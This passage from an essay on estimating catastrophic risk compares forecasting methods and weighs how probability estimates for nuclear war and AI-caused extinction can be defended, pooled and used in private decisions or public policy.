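| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by past performance | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi, IDEA and similar protocols | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
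| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

None of the ten methods was rated best overall. Beard and colleagues recommend using structured protocols more widely, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys are common. The ratings are informal and measure how a method works, so a high rating for rigour is not evidence that the method's forecasts are accurate.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) summarises his published reply in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that the methods with better results were harder to use. He also argued that the probability of a catastrophe means little until the analyst has set a minimum severity, because a nuclear war that kills a million people and one that ends civilisation have different probabilities. He added that analysts don't always need to quantify a risk,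 because an action that reduces it and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. In his view, officials also often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but think researchers could easily improve on both. They add that whether a probability claim is appropriate depends on its context. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position, since they too object to one use of the numbers but allow others.

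### Which uses the arguments support

A Londoner deciding in March 2022 whether to leave the city was making a private decision, so she didn't have to justify her probability to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor exempt such cases, and de Finetti's theory requires only that she be consistent. She could reasonably pool Samotsvety's estimate with Scoblic's. But she would do better to check first whether she would choose differently at 0.03% a year than at 0.44%, because if not, she doesn't need an average.

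Beard and colleagues argue that people who must choose among risks can't avoid quantifying them. A ranking needs less precision than a forecast, but its order should hold across the plausible estimates. Freitas-Groff's priors for AI run from 0.01% to 17% by 2070, while his highest figure for asteroids, bioterrorism and similar threats is 0.06% over 50 years. Most of the AI range is above that figure, but its lower end is below it. This supports placing AI in a high tier for further study, but not claiming that AI is, say, 70 times as dangerous as asteroids, because the asteroid estimate is based on counts of real impacts while the AI estimate depends on which analogies are chosen.

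Numerical forecasts are easiest to defend when they are used to expose disagreement, because nobody has to accept them as correct. Pooling them would hide that disagreement. Scoblic's table shows that he and Samotsvety disagreed fairly little about whether a nuclear war would start and much more about whether it would spread. Numbers can also expose a contradiction in one person's views. Someone might put the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, but say it would rise to one in a thousand after a major AI-assisted cyberattack, which she considers 1% likely. Since 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, her last two figures imply an overall risk at least ten times her first.

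Narayanan and Kapoor's case against relying on these forecasts is strongest when the forecasts would be used to set policy. But the case depends on a political principle as well as on the weakness of the forecasts, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Someone who gives equal weight to protection from other people's risks could reject that principle, since letting AI development continue also exposes people to a danger that some of them reasonably consider high. Governments also already use numbers that reasonable people dispute, such as the economic projections to 2300 behind the social cost of carbon, though those at least start from long records of income. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if the forecasts are so unreliable, they could be confident that restrictions would make things worse.

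Another reader pointed out that even if the experts agreed, a single probability wouldn't tell officials how much a policy would change the risk, which they need to know to judge it. For asteroids or climate change, an analyst can describe a future without any protective measures. This is harder for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable even without a policy, since customers want that. An expert's 10% therefore already reflects some unknown amount of safety work. Officials would have to ask for two forecasts, one with the policy and one without.

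Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are easier to defend, because forecasters can build a record on earlier milestones. They can still mislead officials who don't read how the milestone is defined. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it means little for policy.

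For extinction, as for nuclear war, some decisions are the same under every plausible prior, but others depend on how the analyst averages. If a measure costs $10 billion and would remove 1% of the risk, and the avoided loss is valued at $100 trillion, the measure is worth about $38 billion using Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean and about $0.3 billion using his geometric mean. Officials cannot use evidence about AI to decide which of the two averages to use.
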